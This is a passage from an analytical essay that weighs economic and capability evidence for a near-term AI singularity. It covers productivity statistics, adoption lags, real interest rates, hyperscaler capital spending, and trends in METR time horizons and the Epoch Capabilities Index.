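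It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. Nordhaus expected it to rise, while the Stanford economists think it would eventually fall because each unit of capital would produce more and more. Both can be right about the same economy, depending on how we measure capital. In the table above, the ratio falls to about a quarter of its starting level by year 61 if we count machines without adjusting for quality, but rises enormously if we do adjust. The official figures adjust for some improvements and miss others, so a falling ratio was never good evidence against a singularity.

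To rate an indicator, the lab first estimates its trend and usual variation from data up to 2019, in most cases starting in 1997. It then simulates many possible paths for later years, on the assumption that the trend went flat in 2010. Finally, it compares the latest one-year average with the simulated ones:

- at or below the 20th percentile, the indicator is contradictory evidence;
- between the 20th and 80th, it is neutral;
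- from the 80th up to the 95th, it is mild evidence of a transformation;
- at the 95th or above, it is strong evidence.

These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
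| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of labour productivity; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |
| Contradictory | None |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that growth in labour and capital can't explain. The two supply-chain measures add up what capital earns at every stage of making a product. They would reach 100 per cent if machines could make more machines without human workers.

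The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". An earlier edition of *Tracking the economic singularity*, from June, gave the same ratings except for real interest rates, which it still rated neutral.

Six of the twelve indicators are at or above the 80th percentile. If nothing unusual were happening, we would expect two or three. But three of the six concern information capital, so the six are far from independent pieces of evidence.

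The rules also make it easy for a series that was already rising to get a high rating, because the simulated trend stops in 2010 and a share that keeps climbing at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. The lab chose this deliberately, because a persistent trend is relevant to the kind of slow replacement that Nordhaus described. According to its notes, both indicators rated strong are continuing their historical upward trends, so neither rating shows that anything has sped up. The three indicators that measure growth directly are all rated neutral.

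### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, was more confident in February 2026, estimating that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4 per cent (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Statisticians had just cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters thought GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter. If output had grown that fast with so few extra workers, productivity must have risen sharply. Brynjolfsson thinks firms are beginning to benefit from years of investment in AI, which would fit the "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology's gains appear only after a costly period of adjustment. He said several more periods of sustained growth would be needed to confirm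 a lasting change. By contrast, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw AI "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

The official figure was lower, with productivity on average 2.1 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics numbers reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Brynjolfsson was right about the direction of the revisions. The Bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked for the six quarters up to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. But business output grew at a rate of only 1.5 per cent in the fourth quarter. That figure excludes government and farms, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3.7 per cent for GDP, but it is much weaker than the early signs suggested.

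US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary widely, and the same measure was 5.2 per cent a year earlier. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 2.1 per cent, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* confirms. It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year in the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous cycle, from 2007 to 2019. Growth in the latest year was therefore no faster than in the rest of the current cycle.

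*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the improvement mostly reflects a delayed adjustment to the pandemic rather than AI. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner. When they later let hours shrink, output per hour rose without any new technology. Labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output growth has barely changed. In the technology boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent to about 5 per cent a year.

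Luck supports this by comparing industries. Growth in hours worked slowed most after 2021 in the industries that had held on to the most workers until then. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted where this happened or where productivity sped up. He also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate that total factor productivity grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, after removing the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder.

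This is good evidence that AI did not cause most of the early improvement. It is weaker evidence about the period that matters most, because the industry productivity data end in 2024, before AI agents became widely useful. The third quarter of 2026 also looks a little different from Luck's account, since output grew at a rate of 3.7 per cent while hours hardly changed. One preliminary quarter is not enough to settle the matter, but if that pattern lasted for several years, workers left over from the pandemic would no longer be a convincing explanation.

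The dispute does little to settle the absence argument. Even if productivity did grow by 2.7 per cent in 2025 and AI was entirely responsible, that is 1.3 percentage points above average, which is compatible with an ordinary technology boom like that of the 1990s, which did not lead to a singularity. If AI contributed nothing, that would still be only weak evidence against a take-off that begins in AI research.

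Labour's share of US business output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune. The remaining 47 per cent went mostly to owners of capital. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach 80 per cent. It would reach that level sooner in his model, but the United States isn't following the model's path. In the table, capital's share reaches 47 per cent around year 25, when output per worker is growing by 7 per cent a year, more than three times the current US rate. The most likely reason for the difference is that all capital in the model improves by 10 per cent a year, whereas most real capital consists of buildings, vehicles and other things that improve much more slowly than computers.

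## Delays before new technology shows in output, and signs that come sooner

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s. Economists call this the Solow paradox. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and many economists credit computers with much of the increase. Anyone who had concluded from the 1987 figures that computers would never matter would have been wrong, and it could be the same mistake to dismiss AI because it doesn't show in today's figures.

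The economic historian Paul David answered Solow with the earlier example of electrification in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power capacity of American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then surged in the 1920s, and David linked about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that electricity took roughly 40 years to spread from the power sector to manufacturing and services.

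Electric motors worked well from the start, but factories were laid out for steam, with one engine driving every machine through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. That usually meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money.

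### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics while it is going on, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm adopts a new technology, it has to retrain staff, redesign its processes and clean up its data. This work creates lasting value, but national accounts mostly don't record it as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each making one unit of output a year. For two years it moves ten of them to redesigning the business. This creates an asset worth 20 units, which then adds 4 units a year to output, just enough to cover its cost and wear.

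| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Recorded output | Measured productivity | Productivity with the asset counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 104 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

In years 2 and 3, the statisticians count the ten workers but miss what they make, so productivity seems to fall. In year 4, they count the extra output but miss the asset that helped produce it, so productivity seems to jump by more than 15 per cent. The plotted line dips and then rises, a bit like a J, although the firm's true efficiency never changed.

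Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used share prices to estimate the hidden investment in the real economy. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, part of the difference may be assets that the accounts leave out. After correcting for those related to computer hardware and software, they found that the level of US total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The gap took decades to build up, and between those two dates official growth was too low by only about 0.3 percentage points a year. An error of this size, like the measurement errors that Nordhaus considered, could hide AI's first benefits but not explosive growth.

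### How far AI has got

For AI to raise national output, firms have to adopt it, people have to use it for a good part of their work, and the extra work has to turn into products that somebody wants. We have recent evidence on each step.

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share that said they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in four to five years, far faster than factories adopted electricity.

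But firms can adopt AI without using it much. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, much more than in the Census figures, though the two surveys differ in their respondents and in what counts as use. The executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and more than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

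Even heavy use may not lead to many more products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The bottleneck formula would give about this result if writing code were 36 per cent of the work behind a release and the rest took as long as before. Coding 2.8 times as fast would then produce releases 1.3 times as fast. The 36 per cent was chosen to fit the result and was not measured in the study. The missing downloads are harder to explain by a delay, and it may be that people do not want that much more software.

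The lag is real, and we can see roughly where the gains are being delayed, but we can't tell from these surveys how large they will eventually be. A firm that will transform itself in five years might give the same answers today as one that will only use the technology as a slightly better search engine.

### What a lag does to the absence argument

If gains in AI capability take L years to show up in a data series, the latest figure reflects the AI of L years ago. With a ten-year lag, US output in 2026 would reflect the AI of 2016, six years before the release of ChatGPT. Such a series therefore provides little evidence about an event due in less than L years.

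The rule needs a qualification because AI capability may start to accelerate long before an intelligence explosion. The table uses a ten-year lag and covers an intelligence explosion three or thirty years from now, with the acceleration starting five or twenty years before it.

| Intelligence explosion | Capability starts to accelerate | Output starts to accelerate | What flat output in 2026 tells us |
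|---|---|---|---|
| 2029, short run-up | 2024 | 2034 | Nothing |
| 2029, long run-up | 2009 | 2019 | Counts against it |
| 2056, short run-up | 2051 | 2061 | Nothing |
| 2056, long run-up | 2036 | 2046 | Nothing yet |

In the first row, signs of the 2029 explosion already exist but won't show in the output figures until five years after it happens. For an explosion in 2056, there is nothing to see yet, with or without a lag. Output could still show signs ten years before the 2056 explosion if the run-up is long, but it can't show any before the 2029 one unless the run-up began before 2019. Waiting for output to move is therefore useless for someone worried about 2029, though reasonable for someone worried about the 2050s.

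However, the same lag also counts against predictions of a near-term explosion in output. If AI always takes ten years to affect output, the machines behind explosive growth in 2029 must have existed in 2019, and they didn't. Anyone who blames flat output on a fixed ten-year lag therefore can't consistently predict an *economic* singularity within three years. They can still predict that AI capability will explode by then and that the economy will follow later. To predict explosive output by then, they have to argue that the lag is about to get much shorter.

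Gains from a new technology also usually arrive gradually, because some firms adopt it early. Suppose the average delay is ten years, and each year the economy realises the same fraction of the remaining gain. It then realises about 26 per cent of the total gain in the first three years. If the technology could raise output by 3 per cent, output would be less than 1 per cent higher by then, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. If it could triple output, output would already be about half as high again. Lags hide small gains much better than large ones, so the absence of unusual growth is decent evidence that no AI capable of tripling output has been on general sale for the past few years, but poor evidence about a system released next year.

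### Whether anyone could refute the appeal to lags

The claim that a technology's effects haven't shown up yet is compatible with any data unless the person making it says how long the delay will last. David's account of electrification was better because it connected the delay to something he could measure. Manufacturing productivity surged when about half of the sector's power capacity had switched to electricity, and the reason for the delay could be seen in the factory buildings.

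Anyone who uses lags to explain AI's missing gains would likewise have to specify which step is delaying them and predict the order in which progress will appear: first more firms using AI, then longer hours of use, then more finished products and finally more output. Firms that reorganised early should pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. If most firms came to use AI for most of their office work and productivity still hadn't risen ten years later, the lag explanation would have failed. A smaller test will come around 2029, when the executives' forecast of 1.4 per cent in Yotzov and colleagues' study can be checked.

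It is harder to say whether capable AI would shorten the lag, but there are good reasons to think it would. An AI system reaches its users over the internet, whereas a factory owner in 1900 needed a new building. More importantly, much of the delay in earlier cases came from the human work of reorganising, and an AI that can do any office job could do that work too. Firms might hardly need to reorganise to use a system that behaves like a remote employee, since they already know how to hire people. New firms can also start without the habits that slow old ones down.

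However, much of the delay has causes other than a shortage of intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between when AI *could* do a researcher's job at the same cost and when it actually does, because slow diffusion or regulation can keep people in the job in the meantime. They are discussing AI research, where the employers are the AI companies themselves. The gap could easily be longer in hospitals or construction.

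Cost can also delay a new technology's effect on output. In a model by Trammell and Korinek, the technology for machines that can do any job already exists, but nobody builds them until wages are high enough. If capital earns a third of all income, robots become worth building once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can replace one worker. With robots at $1 million each, that threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. Below it, an economist would see ordinary growth and no trace of the robots in output. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably arrive at some point "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent". Their argument gives no date, so it supports treating the absence of explosive growth as weak evidence against a near-term singularity, but it doesn't support an early date. Cheaper robots would shorten the wait, since halving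 their price halves the amount of capital the economy needs first.

I think a lag of decades is unlikely for AI that can do nearly all office work cheaply, and quite likely for AI that can't. Today's systems are somewhere in between, so the length of the lag is about as uncertain as the date of the singularity.

### Why interest rates should move first

Some quantities should change as soon as people expect a singularity, even before output grows faster. The most discussed is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow. If enough people think that way, demand for loans exceeds supply and the real interest rate rises.

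Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, add that the fear of extinction should have the same effect, since nobody saves for a future they don't expect to see. An investor who thinks AI will make everyone rich and one who thinks it will kill everyone should therefore both push rates up. The simplest version of their argument is a standard formula:

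r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is how impatient people are, including any chance of dying first, and σ is how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, a rise in growth from 1 per cent to 30 per cent a year would raise the interest rate from 2 per cent to 31 per cent, which would be easy to notice.

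Earlier researchers often found little connection between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues think this is partly because those researchers had to guess what inflation people had expected. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, which pay out more when prices rise, so their yields are close to real interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields over 10, 15 and 20 years accompanied faster growth over the same periods. These periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. Chow and colleagues also found that real rates and growth forecasts rise together in a survey of professional forecasters covering 89 countries.

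In a blog post preceding the paper, Chow and colleagues used this to argue that, because 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same reasoning and added that firms AI could replace should already be losing value if transformative AI were near.

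### How much a low interest rate rules out

The figure of 31 per cent assumes that everyone is certain of a singularity. If investors only thought one was possible, the effect would be much smaller, and we can use the same formula to calculate how much smaller. Suppose consumption grows by 1 per cent a year for ten years, then either continues at that rate or grows by 30 per cent a year for the next twenty.

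| Investors' probability of explosive growth | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 20.5% |

The yield barely moves until investors are close to certain of explosive growth. After twenty years of such growth, people would be about 190 times richer, and a bond payment would be worth practically nothing to them. Almost all of the bond's price today therefore comes from the possibility that growth stays ordinary. A 20 per cent chance of explosive growth lowers the price by about 20 per cent, which, spread over thirty years, adds only 0.8 percentage points to the yield.

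The yield on 30-year US inflation-linked bonds was 2.7 per cent in about May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. This is close to the yield in the 20 per cent row, but slightly more impatient investors (ρ of 1.7 per cent) who had never heard of AI would produce the same yield, so we can't conclude that investors give a singularity a 20 per cent chance. If the formula is roughly right, though, the yield is too low for investors to be nearly certain of explosive growth within ten years.

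Shorter bonds are more sensitive to a nearer date, so their yields are more useful for testing a forecast for 2029. If investors gave a 20 per cent chance to growth jumping to 30 per cent in three years, the yield on a ten-year bond would rise from 2.0 to 3.9 per cent.

Chow and colleagues themselves list several cases in which the formula can also fail altogether. People save more as a precaution when the future is uncertain, so news that makes both very good and rather bad outcomes more likely could lower the interest rate. If people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if new products keep people as eager to spend as ever. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

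Inequality might be the most serious complication in using interest rates as an early sign of faster growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If AI's gains go mainly to people who own shares, everyone else may expect to become poorer and so save more in safe bonds. Whether faster growth raises or lowers interest rates then depends on who receives the gains, which nobody knows yet.

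A simpler problem is that interest rates measure what investors expect, so they can signal a singularity only if investors see it coming. Their sensitivity is the chance that investors would have noticed multiplied by the chance that their belief would then have moved the rate visibly. If each chance is one half, the sensitivity is only 0.25, and a flat interest rate lowers a 20 per cent probability of a near-term singularity to about 16 or 17 per cent.

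### Rates have risen, but apparently not because of AI

Real interest rates have risen. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of the US natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would hold once booms and slumps had passed, have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, after decades of decline. We would expect this kind of rise if the interest-rate argument is right, but it would also fit an ordinary technology boom. Real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, from a higher starting point than today's, as Klein points out on his site The Overshoot.

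To test whether AI was responsible for the rise in the natural rate, Christensen and Rudebusch took four daily estimates of the rate, all based on bond prices, and added up each estimate's changes in the three days around every major AI release in the first half of the 2020s. If news about AI had driven the rise, much of it should have happened on those days. Instead, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for perhaps a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the increase a puzzle.

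This method would miss investors who gradually changed their minds about AI between releases. Still, if AI caused the rise, we should not see a fall every time AI news arrives, unless the simple theory is wrong.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, had already found the same fall in long-term US bond yields. They looked at 30 release dates of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields at some maturities fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and were still lower six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. (Christensen and Rudebusch followed their approach to choosing dates, so the two papers are not independent confirmation of each other.)

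The standard formula implies that better AI made investors *less* optimistic about growth. The fall corresponds to a drop per release of about 0.05 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, or of about 0.1 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity. It seems odd that good news for AI would have either effect, and economists have suggested other explanations. AI's gains might go to wealthy households that save a lot and want somewhere safe to put the money. Or AI might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer, an explanation Andrews and Farboodi attribute to Kung and others. Kung and Paron describe the same puzzle in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

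Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of assets not directly related to AI. That seems fair, but it weakens the argument that a transformation isn't near because interest rates don't show the expected pattern. That argument requires agreement on the pattern before looking at the data, and economists now have respectable models in which an approaching transformation raises rates and others in which it lowers them. Even central bankers disagree about the effects of a much milder AI boom. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold inflation down, which implies a lower rate.

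### What AI spending implies

Companies that expect to earn a lot of money from AI have to build data centres first. Wachter and Wachter added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

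For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s. The 2026 column comes mostly from the companies' own plans. The 2027 column is Wachter and Wachter's estimate from contracts and leases, because no company had announced a total for that year.

They then asked how productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even. In 2022, they assume, the companies were only replacing equipment as it wore out. Such equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, so spending of $155 billion implies a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies will spend $2,452 billion in total. Part of this replaces worn-out equipment and the rest enlarges the stock. In the model, the most profitable stock of equipment rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity jumps by a factor of m, the numbers have to satisfy

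m = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 = 2.69

The companies are therefore behaving as if AI had made their AI business about 2.7 times as productive. Much of this result depends on spending that hasn't happened yet. The same formula gives 2.4 if spending in 2027 stays at the 2026 level, and 1.7 if spending in both years were at the 2025 level.

A jump of this size in such a small sector adds only about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030. To get a larger effect, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50 per cent to represent maximum uncertainty, so the odds in the next table are assumptions rather than estimates from the investment data.

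| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | Safe interest rate afterwards (3.6% without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 3.8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 4.0% |
| "Singularity" | Two | 25% | 58% | 4.2% |

They use the word "singularity" loosely. An extra 58 per cent over seven years is a little under 7 per cent a year. Added to ordinary growth, that would make the United States grow about as fast as South Korea did from 1960 to 1990, when South Korean income per person rose thirteenfold. Such growth would be extraordinary for a rich country, but not many times faster than any seen before.

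For the years after 2030, the paper uses share prices. In May 2026 the dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1 per cent of its price. If investors want a return of 8 per cent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 per cent a year, which in the model means another jump in AI productivity every 25 years or so. This is the weakest step in the paper, because it attributes high share prices entirely to AI and assumes that the whole market's dividends will grow like those of the AI sector.

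The main inference also has an obvious gap, which Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. Spending shows what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers turned out to need. Companies in a race may also overbuild, because each is paying for a share of the market that only one can have. Treating each company as if it expected to win alone still gives productivity jumps of between 2.0 times for Amazon and 6.1 times for Oracle, so the race doesn't explain the whole result. But the five companies read the same forecasts and compete for the same customers, so their spending decisions are hardly independent evidence.

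### Whether bonds and data centres agree

At first sight, technology investment and the bond market contradict each other. Technology companies are spending as though something enormous were coming, while bond investors are lending to the US government for thirty years at 2.7 per cent above inflation. One subject of the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, was still why Silicon Valley's growth expectations aren't showing up in interest rates.

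In the last scenario of Wachter and Wachter's model, the safe interest rate is only about half a percentage point higher than it would be without AI. Expected growth raises the rate, but because that growth comes in rare, unpredictable jumps, people become cautious, which lowers it again. Faster growth would also make government debt safer, which Wachter and Wachter think could lower US yields by 0.2 to 0.4 points and offset most of the remaining increase. The natural rate has already risen by more than this since 2020, for reasons nobody has identified. Interest rates could therefore look as they do now whether or not the companies are right.

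Neither bond investors nor AI companies are acting as if growth of 30 per cent a year were certain. Bond yields are too low for that, and the companies' spending, though huge, makes sense for a boom that adds 5 per cent to GDP.

Interest rates may not rise even if a singularity is near, so this sign has low sensitivity and its absence is only weak evidence against one. Capital spending is a highly sensitive sign, at least for an economic singularity, because the building has to come first. If the five companies were still spending $150 billion a year, that would be a good reason to doubt such a singularity before 2030. Their spending has risen, so critics can't use this version of the absence argument. But the increase adds only a little evidence for a near-term singularity, because capital spending also has a high false-alarm rate. Investors poured money into railways and fibre-optic cable,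 and no singularity followed.

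## Trends in AI capability scores

Output depends on how firms use AI, and investment depends on what their managers expect from it. Tests of AI models are a more direct place to look for signs of a near-term singularity, because they show gains in capability almost at once. They also let us check a common premise of the absence argument, that AI is not improving at a fast exponential rate.

In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that AI progress was too slow and incremental to lay the groundwork for an intelligence explosion. The writer saw a moderate improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and another from GPT-4 to o3-mini, but no exponential trend faster than Moore's Law. A reader replied with METR's measurements, in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete had doubled about four times in two years. The reader took Moore's Law to mean one doubling in that time.

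The writer answered that the result depends on which tasks we choose. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, the GPT models up to GPT-4.5 had scored at or near zero, so a chart of their results would be mostly flat. The reader pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models had gone from 0.8 to 4 per cent in about a year, which is more than two doublings. The writer noted that almost anything can double faster than Moore's Law if it starts low enough. The writer eventually dropped the comparison with Moore's Law but kept the conclusion.

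### METR's time horizon

An AI system's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the average human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

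GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) then expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The table gives 95 per cent intervals where METR published them.

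| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set | Yearly growth, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Every trend in the table is much faster than Moore's Law. The figures for recent years are less certain than the long-run trend, because changing the test tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. A doubling time of about four months is a fair summary of the period since 2024.

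If the whole series were one exponential, the doubling time would be about the same in every row. It gets shorter, so growth has sped up since 2019, but we can't tell whether it sped up gradually or switched once from one exponential to another. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This acceleration looks gradual, but the yearly estimates rest on only a handful of record-setting models each.

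The human times are a weak point. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample of people is small and biased and that its tasks are contrived. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests the effect of errors in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a plausible systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version, since multiplying all the time horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged.

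Errors in measuring how long tasks take people could distort the trend only if they differ between short and long tasks. METR had timed people on 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are too high, recent growth looks faster than it was. Growth would look slower than it was if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

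### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. GPT-4 would fail nearly every question on today's hardest tests, while the latest models answer nearly every question on the tests of 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) connects the two through models that took both easy and hard tests. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

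where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. A computer then finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the scores together. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

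| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that from April 2024 to December 2025 the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the rate was about 16 points a year. The index therefore sped up once, in 2024, and has risen at a roughly steady rate since.

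If the pace had doubled to 30 points a year when GPT-5 came out, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 182 instead of 167. That difference is as large as a normal year's progress, so the ECI would very probably have shown it. The steady trend is therefore good evidence that progress in publicly known models did not speed up that much between August 2025 and September 2026.

### The same progress in different units

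The ECI rises by a constant amount and the time horizon by a constant percentage, but one can be converted into the other. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. A gain of 15 points a year is then three doublings a year, or one every four months. The rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, is one doubling every seven or eight months. These figures are close to METR's own, so the faster rise in the ECI and the faster doubling of time horizons are probably the same event. The match does not independently confirm the acceleration, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had tested.

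The next table shows a hypothetical AI system that gains 15 ECI points a year. Every five-point gain doubles its time horizon and triples its odds of answering a question correctly on one benchmark.

| Year | ECI points gained | Time horizon | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.5 minutes | 0.04% |
| 1 | 15 | 1 hour | 1% |
| 2 | 30 | 8 hours | 21% |
| 3 | 45 | 64 hours | 88% |
| 4 | 60 | 512 hours | 99.5% |

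The system improves steadily throughout, but its benchmark score barely moves in the first year, rises over the next two years in a way that could be mistaken for an explosion, and is flat after year 4. The flat scores on ARC-AGI-2 were therefore weak evidence of slow progress, and a later jump would have been equally weak evidence of an explosion.

Scores rose in a similar way on ARC-AGI-3, a successor that puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the best score was about half a per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions.

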